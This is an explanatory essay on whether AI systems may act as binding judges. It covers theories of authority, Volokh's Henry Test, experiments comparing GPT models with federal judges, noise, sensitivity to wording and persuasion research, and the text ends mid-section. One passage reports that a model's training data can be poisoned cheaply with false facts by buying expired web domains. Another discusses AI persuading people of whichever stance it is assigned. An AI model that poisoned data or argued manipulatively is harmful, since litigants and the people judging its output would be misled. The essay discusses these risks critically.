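# Whether AI systems can be trusted with authoritative judgment, and the case for keeping judicial roles human

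## What is being claimed when people say only humans should judge?

An AI judge is an AI system that makes the binding decision in a dispute. The term excludes software that searches case law, drafts text or makes recommendations for a human who then decides. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about AI judges since at least the 1970s. Some hold that only humans should judge, however accurate the machines become. Others see judges as a means to fair and sound decisions, and would give the job to whatever decides best.

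"Only humans should judge" can express different worries, sometimes held by the same person. In Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, remarked that an algorithm could have produced *Dred Scott* or *Korematsu*, the US Supreme Court rulings that denied citizenship to Black Americans and upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans. But the algorithm, he said, would not know decades later that it had misjudged. A machine that performed better might overcome that objection. Calo also said that taking people out entirely would deprive the justice system of its human touch, an objection that would apply even to a machine with a flawless record.

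### What makes a judgment binding

Suppose someone buys a used car and the gearbox fails within two weeks. The repair costs £500. The buyer says the seller hid the fault, but the seller says he mentioned the noise on the test drive. They describe the dispute to an AI system, which concludes that the seller should pay.

If the system is only an adviser, the seller may ignore its conclusion or weigh it alongside his own memory of the test drive. Similarly, if it predicts that a judge would probably order him to pay, he can settle or take his chances in court. But if he and the buyer signed an agreement beforehand to accept the system's ruling, the system is an arbitrator, and he owes the £500 even if he still thinks the ruling is wrong about the test drive. If he signed nothing, but the buyer filed a claim and the state has made the system its court for small claims, he still owes the money,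 and bailiffs can come for it.

Arbitrators and courts both adjudicate: they make binding decisions in particular disputes by applying rules to the facts they find. Their rulings are authoritative judgments, which bind the parties because of who made them and how, whether or not the parties agree. Arbitrators and tribunal members have quasi-judicial roles, meaning that they sit outside the courts but issue binding decisions on disputes or entitlements.

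The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used an arbitrator to explain what authority is. In the version that the blog Philosophical Disquisitions gave in *Raz and argument from authority part one* (2013), one neighbour needs quiet evenings for his work, the other plays music to unwind, and they agree to let a third person weigh both sets of reasons and settle the matter. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, breaks Raz's theory into three claims, which fit the car dispute well enough:

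- **Dependence.** The arbitrator should decide on reasons that already apply to the parties, such as what the seller said and what state the gearbox was in.
- **Pre-emption.** The ruling purports to replace the parties' own judgment about what to do. The seller does not put it on the scales beside his memory of the test drive; it takes the place of the weighing. (He may still pay because he privately agrees. As a note in *The Service Conception*, a paper on Raz's theory, points out, Raz never meant to exclude reasons that favour the same act as the ruling.)
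- **Normal justification.** An authority is justified to the extent that people are more likely to do what they have reason to do by following it than by following their own judgment.

Taken on its own, the normal justification thesis favors AI judges, because it sets a standard of performance and does not mention what sort of thing the authority is. Buyers and sellers are poor judges of their own quarrels, so a system that settled car disputes correctly nine times in ten would probably meet that standard. But people must also be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate, a condition Placani discusses in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A system would therefore not qualify if buyers and sellers had no way to tell that its record was good.

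Many philosophers think this thesis grants authority too easily. The full title of Himma's article, which continues *Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do*, is more or less the objection. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that helping someone comply better with his reasons is the wrong kind of reason for having authority over him. It may show that the seller would be wise to listen, but not that anyone has the standing to demand £500 from him. His signature helps to supply that standing in the arbitration, but nothing similar does so in the court, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* rejects the thesis as a test of legitimacy for political authorities in particular. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledged that many readers had found his account implausible and perhaps too thin. He modified parts of it and defended the rest.

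How much accuracy contributes to an AI judge's legitimacy depends on whether Raz or Darwall is right. By Raz's standard, a demonstrably accurate system is close to being a legitimate court. On Darwall's view, even a perfectly accurate system could lack something legitimacy requires, and people who want only human judges then have to say what is missing and why no machine could have it.

A wrong ruling about the gearbox costs somebody £500, but the stakes in sentencing are much higher. A judge who sends a burglar to prison for two years takes away time that no later correction can give back, does so without the burglar's consent, and expresses blame on the public's behalf. The sentence is also harder to check. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, separated decisions under clear standards, such as which horse to back, from decisions under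 fuzzy ones, such as what grade to give a student. A bettor who keeps picking winners need not explain his choices, but a professor has to justify grades because nobody can count the correct ones. The car dispute is fairly close to the horse race, since either the seller mentioned the noise or he did not. A two-year sentence for burglary is much more like the grade, so checking it depends a good deal on the reasons the judge gives.

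### The argument in premises

Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. Whoever holds a judicial role must have a certain property.
2. AI systems lack that property.
3. So AI systems may not hold a judicial role.

We can call (1) the role premise and (2) the machine premise. The main candidates for the property are sincerity, accountability and trustworthiness. Sincerity means giving as one's reasons only those that one believes justify the decision. Accountability means being subject to demands for reasons, to correction and to sanction. Trustworthiness means deserving trust, which on the accounts relevant here is reliance plus an expectation about the other party's commitment or goodwill. People rely on a boiler, but nobody has betrayed them when it fails. If the seller reads "I find that you knew about the fault", he might wonder whether the system that wrote it believes it, who will answer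 for the finding if it is false, and whether he could reasonably feel wronged by the system.

The role premise has two readings for each property. On the constitutive reading, nothing counts as a judgment without the property, just as a parrot that squawks "I promise" has made no promise. On the instrumental reading, a judgment made without the property still counts as one but tends to be worse.

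| Property | Constitutive reading | Instrumental reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | To rule is to state what one believes justifies the outcome, so a system without beliefs issues no rulings | Judges who give pretended reasons can hide bad ones |
| Accountability | A ruling is an act that its maker answers for, so a system that cannot answer has not ruled | Judges who face no appeal or sanction grow careless |
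| Trustworthiness | To judge is to accept a trust, so a system that cannot betray one cannot hold the office | Untrustworthy judges favour friends, and people stop bringing them disputes |

The machine premise has to match the role premise. If the role premise is constitutive, the machine premise must concern what machines are, such as whether a system has beliefs or can be answerable to anyone. If the role premise is instrumental, the question is whether a system without the property rules worse, and something else might make up for the lack. For example, fear of sanction keeps a human judge careful, but a program with no career or local friendships may not need it.

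People can easily confuse an instrumental objection to machine judges with an objection to what machines are. For example, someone might argue that insincere judges do harm, that a machine believes nothing and so cannot be sincere, and that machines therefore may not judge. The first premise is a plausible instrumental claim, but the second is only about what machines are. The conclusion does not follow, because the harm came from human judges who hid their real motives behind false reasons, and nobody has yet shown that a system without beliefs does the same harm.

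The conclusion that only humans should judge also has different versions. "An AI cannot judge" goes with the constitutive reading, on which nothing an AI system produces counts as a judgment. "An AI may not judge" means that giving an AI the role would be wrong even if it could judge, perhaps because of what people are owed. "An AI should not judge yet" is a claim about current systems and evidence, and anyone who makes it should be ready to say what evidence would change their mind. Schmidt, a professor of law and IT at Leiden, separates capacity from permission by granting as a working hypothesis that computers can adjudicate and then asking whether they ought to.

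Saying that an AI "cannot" judge could mean that it lacks the ability to make decisions or that it lacks the power to make them, a distinction Moor draws. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Similarly, a legislature could give an AI system the power to settle car disputes tomorrow, whatever its ability. Someone who says that an AI cannot judge must then say that its orders would be binding but would not be judgments. That position isn't absurd, because the buyer and the seller could agree to toss a coin for the £500, and the toss would settle the dispute without anyone judging it.

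The argument above is an objection to replacing judges. It does not apply to a court that uses software to find precedents while a human weighs them and decides, because the software has no judicial role there. It is harder to say whether the argument applies when a human signs a decision that software wrote.

### Weizenbaum and D'Amato

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. The law professor Anthony D'Amato (1977) recounts in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it, and that practising psychiatrists proposed to treat several hundred patients an hour by computer. Weizenbaum was appalled and wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

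Weizenbaum's book discusses judges alongside psychiatrists. He grants that computers can make judicial decisions, and that some may even be "correct" (his quotation marks), but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This is a "may not" claim, and Weizenbaum (1976) confirmed in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he meant it that way. McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had read the book as saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum replied that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence, and that it was "genuinely a main point" that there are tasks computers should not do. The book is less consistent than this reply, though. David Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum says that "judgment" is not the proper word for what a computer does, since it only calculates, and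 this sounds like "cannot". Berry also quotes the book's conclusion that nobody now knows how to make a computer wise, so people should for now keep work that calls for wisdom away from computers. Because Weizenbaum put a "now" in both halves of that sentence, it reads like "not yet".

He justified the "may not" by arguing that a computer does not grow up among people as people do, so its intelligence must remain alien to a range of human affairs. He added, to McCarthy, that lobotomy "cures" some disorders too, and that a patient whose therapist is a machine will come to see himself as an object. He was discussing therapy, but the point applies fairly easily to a defendant, and a good rate of cures or correct verdicts would not refute it.

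Others at the time treated computers' alienness as a practical problem. Benjamin Kuipers, in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), a note from MIT's AI laboratory, thought a computer was the wrong choice for a judge because judges need to share a culture with the people before them. He called this a technical judgment, not a moral one. Moor went further and denied that outsiders must decide badly, since a foreign doctor may treat a people's illnesses better than anyone born among them. He complained that Weizenbaum never said whether the unacceptable "bases" were the machine's inner workings or the justifications it could offer, and never showed that either must always be unacceptable. Moor seems right about this, but he was answering a charge of incompetence, which is separate from the worry about what people become when machines handle them. His own worry was responsibility.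 He noted that one cannot sue a computer, so humans must keep asking how anyone has shown it to be competent and why it should decide at all.

D'Amato thought Weizenbaum ignored costs. Most people cannot afford a therapist, so their choice is a computer or nothing, and anyone who wants to forbid the computer should show that it does harm. He admitted that this argument does not apply neatly to courts, where the parties do not pay the judge. But he asked what exactly would be lost without human judgment, and whether "human judgment" is just a euphemism for arbitrariness, discretion or bias.

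His proposal begins with two assumptions he calls bold: scholars have made the law completely determinate, and a computer would leave no room for discretion. Researchers would code perhaps fifty facts from each of thousands of past cases and record the outcome as +1 if the plaintiff won and −1 if the defendant did. A regression would then score a new case by which group it fits more closely. A positive score, such as 0.476, means the plaintiff wins, a negative score, such as −0.77, means the defendant wins, and a score near zero means the law is evenly divided. Juries would still find the facts. A higher court might review every case that scored between −0.05 and 0.05, and a judge would make the final decision where public policy was at issue.

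He would start with procedure, jurisdiction and choice of law, where litigants spend fortunes on questions that hardly anyone needs a human to settle. He would exclude small claims, such as the used car dispute, because they depend on disputed facts that his computer could not determine. He would also exclude criminal cases, such as the burglar's. They would be the worst place to begin, partly because American juries have sometimes acquitted defendants against the law, a safeguard that a machine bound to follow the law could never provide.

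D'Amato acknowledges that the common law would stop developing, since new rulings would only repeat old ones, and that legislatures would have to do the reforming. He lists impartiality as a benefit, arguing that computers will have no bias unless someone programs it in. This is the weakest part of the essay, because a regression on past rulings reproduces the habits of the judges who made them. Leaving out the litigants' race does not help much if other facts in the file correlate with it. D'Amato saw a harmless version of this problem when he warned that the program might find a link between winning and the number of letters in a party's name.

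He also expected the computer to be used mostly before trial, as "a glorified set of law books". Each side's lawyers would type in the facts they hoped to prove, see who would win on those facts, and then decide whether to settle or go to trial. In the terms used above, this makes the computer more an adviser than a judge. He was less sure about what would happen once computers began to decide the merits. He conceded that Weizenbaum might be right that a machine without empathy would reach bizarre results, and he expected that people would always insist on keeping a Supreme Court to catch them.

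## If an AI's rulings were as good as a judge's, would anything be missing?

D'Amato expected people to keep a human Supreme Court whatever role computers took in lower courts. Volokh (2019), then a law professor at UCLA, saw no need for that exception in *Chief Justice Robots*. He argued, as a thought experiment, that people should in principle accept software as a judge if it could regularly write better opinions than human judges and engineers could protect it from hackers. AI legal analysis was at an early stage in 2019, and he acknowledged that programs might never write a complex, persuasive legal argument.

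### From steam drill to judge

The argument starts from the principle that we should judge whether something can do a job by what it produces and ignore how it works. If a machine diagnoses illnesses reliably enough, patients should use it, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. Volokh treats judging the same way. It makes no difference to him whether software really follows rules, and he values a judge's oath and sense of responsibility only as means to fair and sound results. He does insist on written reasons, because an AI judge that gave rulings without them would have no credibility. It would probably have to publish more opinions than human judges, who decide many motions in one line.

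Volokh takes his standard from the folk song about John Henry, a railroad worker who beat a steam drill in a contest and died of the effort. Volokh says the win was pointless because the railroad could never have hired a whole team of John Henrys, so the drill only had to beat the average crew. In his Modified John Henry Test, or Henry Test, a program and perhaps ten average judges would write opinions in the same ten cases. Ten experts would grade the opinions without knowing who wrote which, and the program would pass if it did at least as well as the average contestant. The comparison group depends on the job, so a program meant for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges, while one for car disputes would have to match whoever hears small claims now.

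Volokh would have the graders judge opinions by how persuasive they are. Readers can tell whether they agree with an opinion after reading it, whereas experts disagree about what is fair or correct, and a single expert may think several answers defensible. By persuasion he means actual agreement with the result, since most lawyers have at some point called an argument persuasive without changing their minds. A court that also wants compassion can tell the graders to look for it. Volokh thinks a machine could write the most compassionate judgments even if it cannot be compassionate itself.

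He handles questions of fact differently, because they have right answers. To test whether a program could tell if the seller mentioned the noise, he would show recorded testimony to the program and to several experienced judges. The testimony would come from cases where the truth is known, perhaps because irrefutable evidence turned up later. The organisers would then count how often each contestant got it right.

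A program that passed would still only draft opinions, so the last step is to let it decide cases. Courts would first use AI to interpret for witnesses, then to draft opinions on a judge's instructions, and then to recommend results. If judges almost never had to correct the recommendations, Volokh would let the program decide, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's briefs and makes her a partner. He also thinks keeping a human in charge has a drawback, because the judge who reviews the draft may like one of the lawyers or be hoping for re-election. Arbitration would be a good place to start, since the parties can consent to it, and a consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases beforehand. He thinks letting AI decide cases in federal courts would generally require amending the U.S. Constitution.

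### Choosing the result that has the best defence

A lawyer's program knows which side it is on, but a judge's program has to pick one. Volokh thinks this adds little difficulty. The program writes the best opinion it can for every possible result, estimates how persuasive each would be, and adopts the winner. In his notation, *R* is the set of possible results, *M*(*r*) is the most persuasive opinion for result *r*, and *P*(*o*) is the persuasiveness of opinion *o* to a particular group of evaluators. The program chooses a result *a* that no other result can beat:

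$$a \in R \ \text{ such that no } b \in R \text{ has } P(M(b)) > P(M(a))$$

Take the car dispute, and suppose a fact-finder has settled that the seller knew the gearbox was failing and said "it's a bit noisy in second" on the test drive. What remains is whether that remark was enough of a warning. The program drafts several opinions and estimates what share of a panel of retired judges would agree with each. These numbers are invented:

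| Result | Line of argument | Share who would agree |
|---|---|---|
| Seller pays £500 | A remark about noise does not warn anyone of a failing gearbox | 0.66 |
| Seller pays £500 | Sellers must disclose every fault they know about | 0.48 |
| Seller pays nothing | The buyer heard the remark and the noise, and bought the car anyway | 0.61 |
| Seller pays nothing | Anyone who buys an old car privately accepts the risk of repairs | 0.59 |
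| Seller pays £250 | Both were careless, so each should bear half | 0.40 |

The best opinions for the three results score 0.66, 0.61 and 0.40, so the program orders the seller to pay £500 and issues the opinion about the noise. The seller had two good arguments and the buyer had only one, but the rule compares only the best opinion for each result. D'Amato wanted a higher court to review cases that scored close to zero, whereas Volokh's rule picks the highest-scoring opinion however small its lead. A legislature could easily add a review for close scores, though.

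The shares add up to more than 100% because each is the share of judges who would agree with an opinion after reading only that one. If 66 judges in a hundred would accept an order to pay £500 and 61 would accept an order to pay nothing, at least 27 would accept both. Those 27 would agree with whichever of the two opinions the program gave them.

### Noise

The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, groups Volokh with Richard Susskind and Cass Sunstein. Susskind, who writes about the future of courts, recommends "outcome-thinking", which means asking whether machines could deliver what judges deliver by other means. He calls it the "AI fallacy" to assume that a machine can do a person's job only by copying how the person does it. Economists have long assessed legal procedure similarly. Hasday (2025) quotes Richard Posner's textbook, in which the goal of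 a procedural system is to minimise the cost of wrong decisions plus the cost of running the system. By that measure, a program that costs less than a judge and errs no more often or more seriously is better.

Sunstein's contribution is a complaint about human judges. With Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, he calls unwanted variability in judgments "noise", and they divide it into three kinds:

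- **Occasion noise:** the same judge rules differently for irrelevant reasons, such as his football team's defeat at the weekend.
- **Level noise:** some judges are harsher than others on average.
- **Pattern noise:** judges differ in whom they are harsh to.

Their worst example is asylum in the United States, where a study found that one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although applications were assigned at random. Sunstein argues that a program with fixed code would give an applicant the same answer in January as in June. He admits that the program might be consistently wrong, but he thinks equal treatment is worth having anyway.

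### Judges and models on the same cases

When Tasioulas wrote, no AI system had passed anything like the Henry Test. Most experiments since then have been simpler, comparing models' decisions with judges' decisions without a blind panel to grade the opinions.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated international war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a human judge, with little success.

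They went on to compare GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the experiment, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and injures him in a crash, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. The researchers varied the place of the accident, the sympathy of the parties, and whether the law supplied a clear rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 got the answer right every time, while the judges made mistakes even when they had a rule to follow. But to score answers under a standard, the researchers had to assume that the standard has a right answer, and legislatures and courts often adopt standards to give judges some discretion.

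Posner and Saran resist the conclusion that the models are already better judges, because GPT-4o's decisions closely matched those of students who had taken part in the earlier experiment, and few people would want those students as judges. According to a Washington Post piece quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, attention to "legally irrelevant" factors could be a human failing or a kind of wisdom. Posner thinks models are unlikely to replace judges soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture he gave.

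The law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguish codified justice from equitable justice. Codified justice applies set rules efficiently and uniformly. Equitable justice fits the decision to each person, and sometimes bends a rule that would otherwise produce an injustice. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both did well at codified justice. The federal judges may have been doing equitable justice, or they may just have liked one defendant more than another. An experiment that scores sympathy as irrelevant cannot show which.

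The Henry Test would not settle this either, because persuasiveness depends on who is on the panel. The 31 federal judges might mark GPT-4o down for ignoring the defendant's circumstances, while a panel of strict formalists might mark it up for the same opinion. Whoever picks the panel therefore picks a philosophy of judging, at least in part. Volokh more or less accepts this, saying that without an objective measure, the best anyone can do is choose evaluators they trust, and that people have to choose human judges somehow too.

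Sentencing is harder to score because nobody knows the correct sentence for a given burglary. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as a benchmark. Every model in the study came closer to that average than the judges did. The article takes this to suggest that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose five judges would give the same burglar 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months. The average is 24 months, and the judges' sentences differ from it by 7.2 months on average. A program that gives him 30 months differs from it by only 6, so it does better than the judges on this measure. But if the right sentence was 12 months, the program is 18 months too harsh, while the judges are too harsh by 12 months on average. Closeness to the average is good evidence that a program has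 less noise than the judges, but it shows greater accuracy only if the judges' average is about right.

### The same case in different words

Sunstein's promise of equal treatment applies to identical cases, which litigants do not supply. One buyer will describe a broken gearbox in three lines, another will describe the same fault in four angry pages, and a language model may respond to the difference. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, asked ChatGPT five legal questions, rewording each one 2,000 times, and its answers changed with the wording. *LLMs in Court* compares GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA on standard sets of legal tasks and reports that minor changes to the prompt, or a change of model, materially affected the legal conclusions. A program that rules differently because a claimant reordered his sentences has much the same fault as a judge who rules differently after a football match.

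Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, because they usually generate text partly at random. Engineers can remove most of that randomness, but sensitivity to wording is a harder problem because wording sometimes ought to matter. For example, "he said it was noisy" and "he said it was only noisy" are slightly different evidence about the warning.

GPT-5 may have had a perfect record despite these findings because it is newer than GPT-4 and more consistent. The researchers also thought the case of the travelling friends had a definite answer, and rewording probably affects close cases most. In the invented table, a rewording that raised the seller's best score by 0.06 would reverse the ruling, but it would make no difference if the scores were 0.95 and 0.05. A court could check for this by having the program decide fifty rewordings of each case and sending the case to a human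 whenever the result changed.

An advantage of programs is that they can be tested for bias more reliably than human judges. Volokh proposes giving a program the same case twice, changing only the witness's race or sex and clearing its first answer from memory in between. A human judge would remember the first version and guess the purpose of the second.

Programs also concentrate risk. A corrupt or confused judge damages one court's cases, while a single program might decide every case in a jurisdiction. Volokh takes this seriously, since attacking the program would be much more worthwhile than bribing one judge. At a discussion reported in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, a panellist cited research by Google scientists finding that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60, for example by buying expired web domains. A program that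 matched the average judge in ten test cases could therefore still be much more dangerous to rely on if it decided millions of cases.

### What a persuaded panel proves

Volokh says the link between writing briefs and judging is probably his most controversial claim. He argues that if an opinion persuades the graders, they have accepted its reasoning and concluded that its result is correct, and he asks what more anyone could reasonably want from it. He acknowledges that persuasion can be manipulative, but answers that the graders would be retired judges with decades of practice at resisting trained persuaders.

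His answer depended partly on how good the persuaders were. In 2019 he thought IBM's debating program had lost to its human opponent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer systems with expert human persuaders. Participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to win their support, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

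Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, raised support by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. The AI systems raised it by a further 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, had done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. After 43 of the debaters studied and practised against the AI in coaching sessions, the gap narrowed only to 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

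In these experiments, experts tried to persuade ordinary participants, so nobody has shown that an AI can outwit a panel of retired judges. Knowledge of the issue helped participants resist a little, and thirty years as a judge may help much more. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among the less informed participants and 5.4 among the better informed.

Much of the AI's lead also came from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Judges have much longer than 95 seconds to write an opinion, so an AI's lead over them might be smaller. But the Henry Test requires only that the program match the average judge, and a system that ties with elite debaters might well do that.

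*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, which found that AI persuades mainly through replies rich in facts and that tailoring a message to the reader matters less, although the evidence on tailoring is mixed. This helps Volokh's case, since a judge ought to be persuaded by facts. But a long list of facts can still be one-sided, and in Hackenburg's experiments the researchers assigned the AI a stance to argue for. Among participants who began by opposing that stance, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. If the AI would have done about as well arguing the opposite side, its success is little evidence of which side was right.

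Volokh's selection rule offers some protection, because the same program argues every side. If better writing makes every opinion more persuasive by the same amount, the same result wins. But writing many drafts and keeping the most persuasive is itself a way of getting better at persuasion, and it may not help all sides equally. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists this method first among the reasons AI might out-persuade people, and compares it to having a team of speechwriters.

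Suppose a stronger program rewrites the two leading opinions in the car dispute. The buyer's case is short, and its score rises from 0.66 to 0.72. The seller's case gives the program more to work with, such as the mileage, the low price and a stack of similar rulings, and its score rises from 0.61 to 0.79, so the seller now pays nothing. The longer opinion may have brought out something that the retired judges would otherwise have missed, in which case the new ruling is right. But its score would also have risen if the added detail had only hidden a weak argument.

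The overlap has also grown, and at least 51 of a hundred judges would now accept either ruling, depending on which opinion they read. If both opinions scored 0.99, at least 98 would accept either ruling, and their agreement would be almost no evidence about who should pay. Persuasiveness is therefore weaker evidence that a ruling is sound when the writers are more skilled.

Volokh asks how people could sensibly tell an AI that it keeps persuading them it is right but is still bad at judging. They can say this about the way the AI reaches its rulings if they learn that it could have persuaded them of the opposite just as easily, though they probably cannot say it about a ruling they now accept.

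Passing the Henry Test would still show that experts could not find fault with the program's opinions any more often than with an average judge's. In easy cases, where no amount of skill can make the losing side look good, that is strong evidence that the rulings are sound. For close cases, the graders should read the best opinions for both sides together, with the same word limit for each. The organisers could also include opinions that misquote a precedent to see how many graders notice. Volokh already uses cases with known answers to test fact-finding, and planted errors would provide some known answers on law.

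### What Tasioulas thinks is missing

Tasioulas argues that even if a program passed all of these tests, its rulings could still lack something of value. He bases his argument on a standard that favours the machine, the rule of law, which he understands narrowly, following the legal theorist Lon Fuller. On this view, laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should act in line with them. Fuller calls the last requirement congruence. Human judges often fall short of it through bias, tiredness or corruption, so it is the requirement on which an AI judge ought to do best. Tasioulas sets aside mercy, equity and democracy, although all three might give him further objections.

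Tasioulas worries that AI systems may fail on unfamiliar facts, that litigants may learn to game them, and that people who no longer decide cases may lose the skill to check the machines. Re and Solow-Niederman add that people may come to feel that law has no place for them. These doubts are about the quality or consequences of the rulings, but Tasioulas thinks that how a judge reaches a ruling also matters. He compares it with choosing a spouse, which people have reason to do themselves even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better.

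Tasioulas takes his model for good judging from Plato's *Laws*, which contrasts two doctors. One is a slave who treats other slaves by trial and error and explains nothing. The other treats free citizens, explains the illness to them, learns from what they say, and prescribes nothing without their consent. Tasioulas thinks the slave doctor resembles a machine-learning system trained on a large amount of data. The free doctor treats his patients as people who can understand and weigh reasons. Tasioulas calls this capacity rational autonomy and thinks the rule of law exists mainly to respect it. He argues that AI judges would undermine this respect in three ways.

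The most familiar objection concerns explainability. A litigant should be able to get an explanation of the ruling and follow it without technical training. The explanation must also justify the ruling in law. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Anyone can follow that explanation, but it gives no good reason to call an animal a wolf. Similarly, a program called Lex Machina apparently predicts the outcome of US patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms. A court that decided cases that way would not be applying patent law. Finally, Tasioulas wants the legal justification to have actually produced the ruling, and he calls one made up afterwards "fool's gold". *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the related argument that any computer can put words on a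 page, and that supporters of AI interpretation have no plausible account yet of what else is needed to make those words a legitimate reading of the law.

He also values answerability, which requires a judge who commits to the law and stands behind the ruling in the particular case. He thinks AI systems cannot make commitments. The remaining value is reciprocity. The seller could have found out what the law counts as a warning before he sold the car. The judge then applies the same law, listens to his argument and replies to it, so the judge and the seller each treat the other as someone who can act on reasons. Tasioulas thinks this conversation is part of what makes a trial valuable, even for someone who expects to lose.

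If a human judge and a program would send the seller the same ruling, word for word, he could understand it, check it against the law and challenge it whichever one sent it. He would therefore keep much of what Tasioulas wants from an explanation. Tasioulas also wants him to have some assurance that the ruling did not match the law by luck. Testing can provide part of that assurance, because a program that relies on snow or on lawyers' names will start making mistakes once testers change those details. But testing cannot give the seller someone who heard him out and takes responsibility for the answer. The argument that something is missing therefore rests mostly on answerability and reciprocity, and less on explainability.

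These values depend on Tasioulas's claim that AI systems lack rational autonomy because they cannot step back from their goals and ask whether the goals are worth having. He applies this to current technology and also to the general AI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes, which could be brilliant at pursuing a goal as pointless as making paper clips. In a note, though, he wonders why a genuinely superintelligent system would fail to recognise objective values. His argument might not apply to a system that recognised them and could commit itself to them, so his objection is narrower than the claim that no machine could ever judge properly.

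A defender of AI judges can reply that Tasioulas compares real machines with ideal judges, when plenty of human judges skim the file and write up their reasons after deciding. Tasioulas answers that human judging at least makes explainability, answerability and reciprocity possible, so people can reasonably hope for them. This offers some comfort to a society trying to improve its courts, but little to a litigant whose judge did not listen.

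Many people never get a hearing before a judge. Tasioulas himself cites OECD research finding that only 46% of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and he reports backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Someone whose case is never heard gets no explanation, and nobody is accountable to him for the result. D'Amato's point about people who cannot afford a therapist applies to him too.

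Tasioulas expects that AI should sometimes replace human judges and sometimes work alongside them. He says the values he defends have to be weighed against more consistent rulings and lower costs, and that the balance will depend on the area of law, the stakes, the available resources and the setting. A country with a five-year queue for small claims could accept his whole argument and still let a program decide the £500 gearbox dispute, while keeping a human judge for the burglar's case.

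## Must a judge be sincere, and can an AI be?

Tasioulas wants a judge who commits to the law and stands behind the ruling. A judge probably cannot stand behind reasons he does not believe, but some judges and scholars think it is acceptable to publish such reasons when doing so helps the court. If they are right, it hardly matters whether an AI judge believes its own opinions. Otherwise, we need to know what is wrong with a human judge's pretence, because the same objection may not apply to a machine's output.

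### Sincerity and candor

Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, argues that judges must believe the reasons they give for their decisions. A law professor at the University of Virginia, he defines sincerity narrowly, by whether the speaker intends to say something and whether he believes it:

| | Believes it | Does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Intends to say it** | Sincere | Insincere |
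| **Does not intend to say it** | Neither | Neither |

The bottom row is for slips of the tongue. Someone who thinks Justice X is always right may muddle two names in a heated argument and say that X is always wrong. He has said something he doesn't believe, but only by mistake.

Legal writers use "candor" for two duties that go beyond sincerity. One is to disclose enough to avoid knowingly misleading people about the decision. The other is to disclose everything the judge thinks relevant to it. In a story that Schwartzman retells, St Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors came up and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He told them the man was not far away, and rowed on. He was sincere, because he believed what he said, but he would have failed the first duty of candor, because he knew he was misleading them.

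A judge can meet one of these duties without meeting the other. Suppose three judges hear the car seller's appeal and agree that he must pay the £500. Judge J has two reasons and thinks either would be enough. One is that a remark about noise does not warn anyone of a failing gearbox. The other is that sellers must disclose every fault they know about, which J prefers because it would extend the law in a way he likes. His colleagues think the second reason is bad law, so J writes a unanimous opinion that mentions only the first. He is sincere and misleads nobody about the court's ground, but he withholds something relevant.

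Schwartzman thinks J has done his duty. Disclosing everything may be admirable, but no judge could fully manage it, and some of what judges consider relevant is insulting to their colleagues. David Shapiro, whose *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) is one of the works Schwartzman builds on, also saw no deception in a majority opinion that goes less far than some of its members would accept. Shapiro thought the problem begins when a judge supports a statement he does not believe.

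J may have been moved mainly by the reason he left out. Sincerity therefore only requires a judge to publish a reason he believes is good enough, even if a different reason moved him.

### From having reasons to believing them

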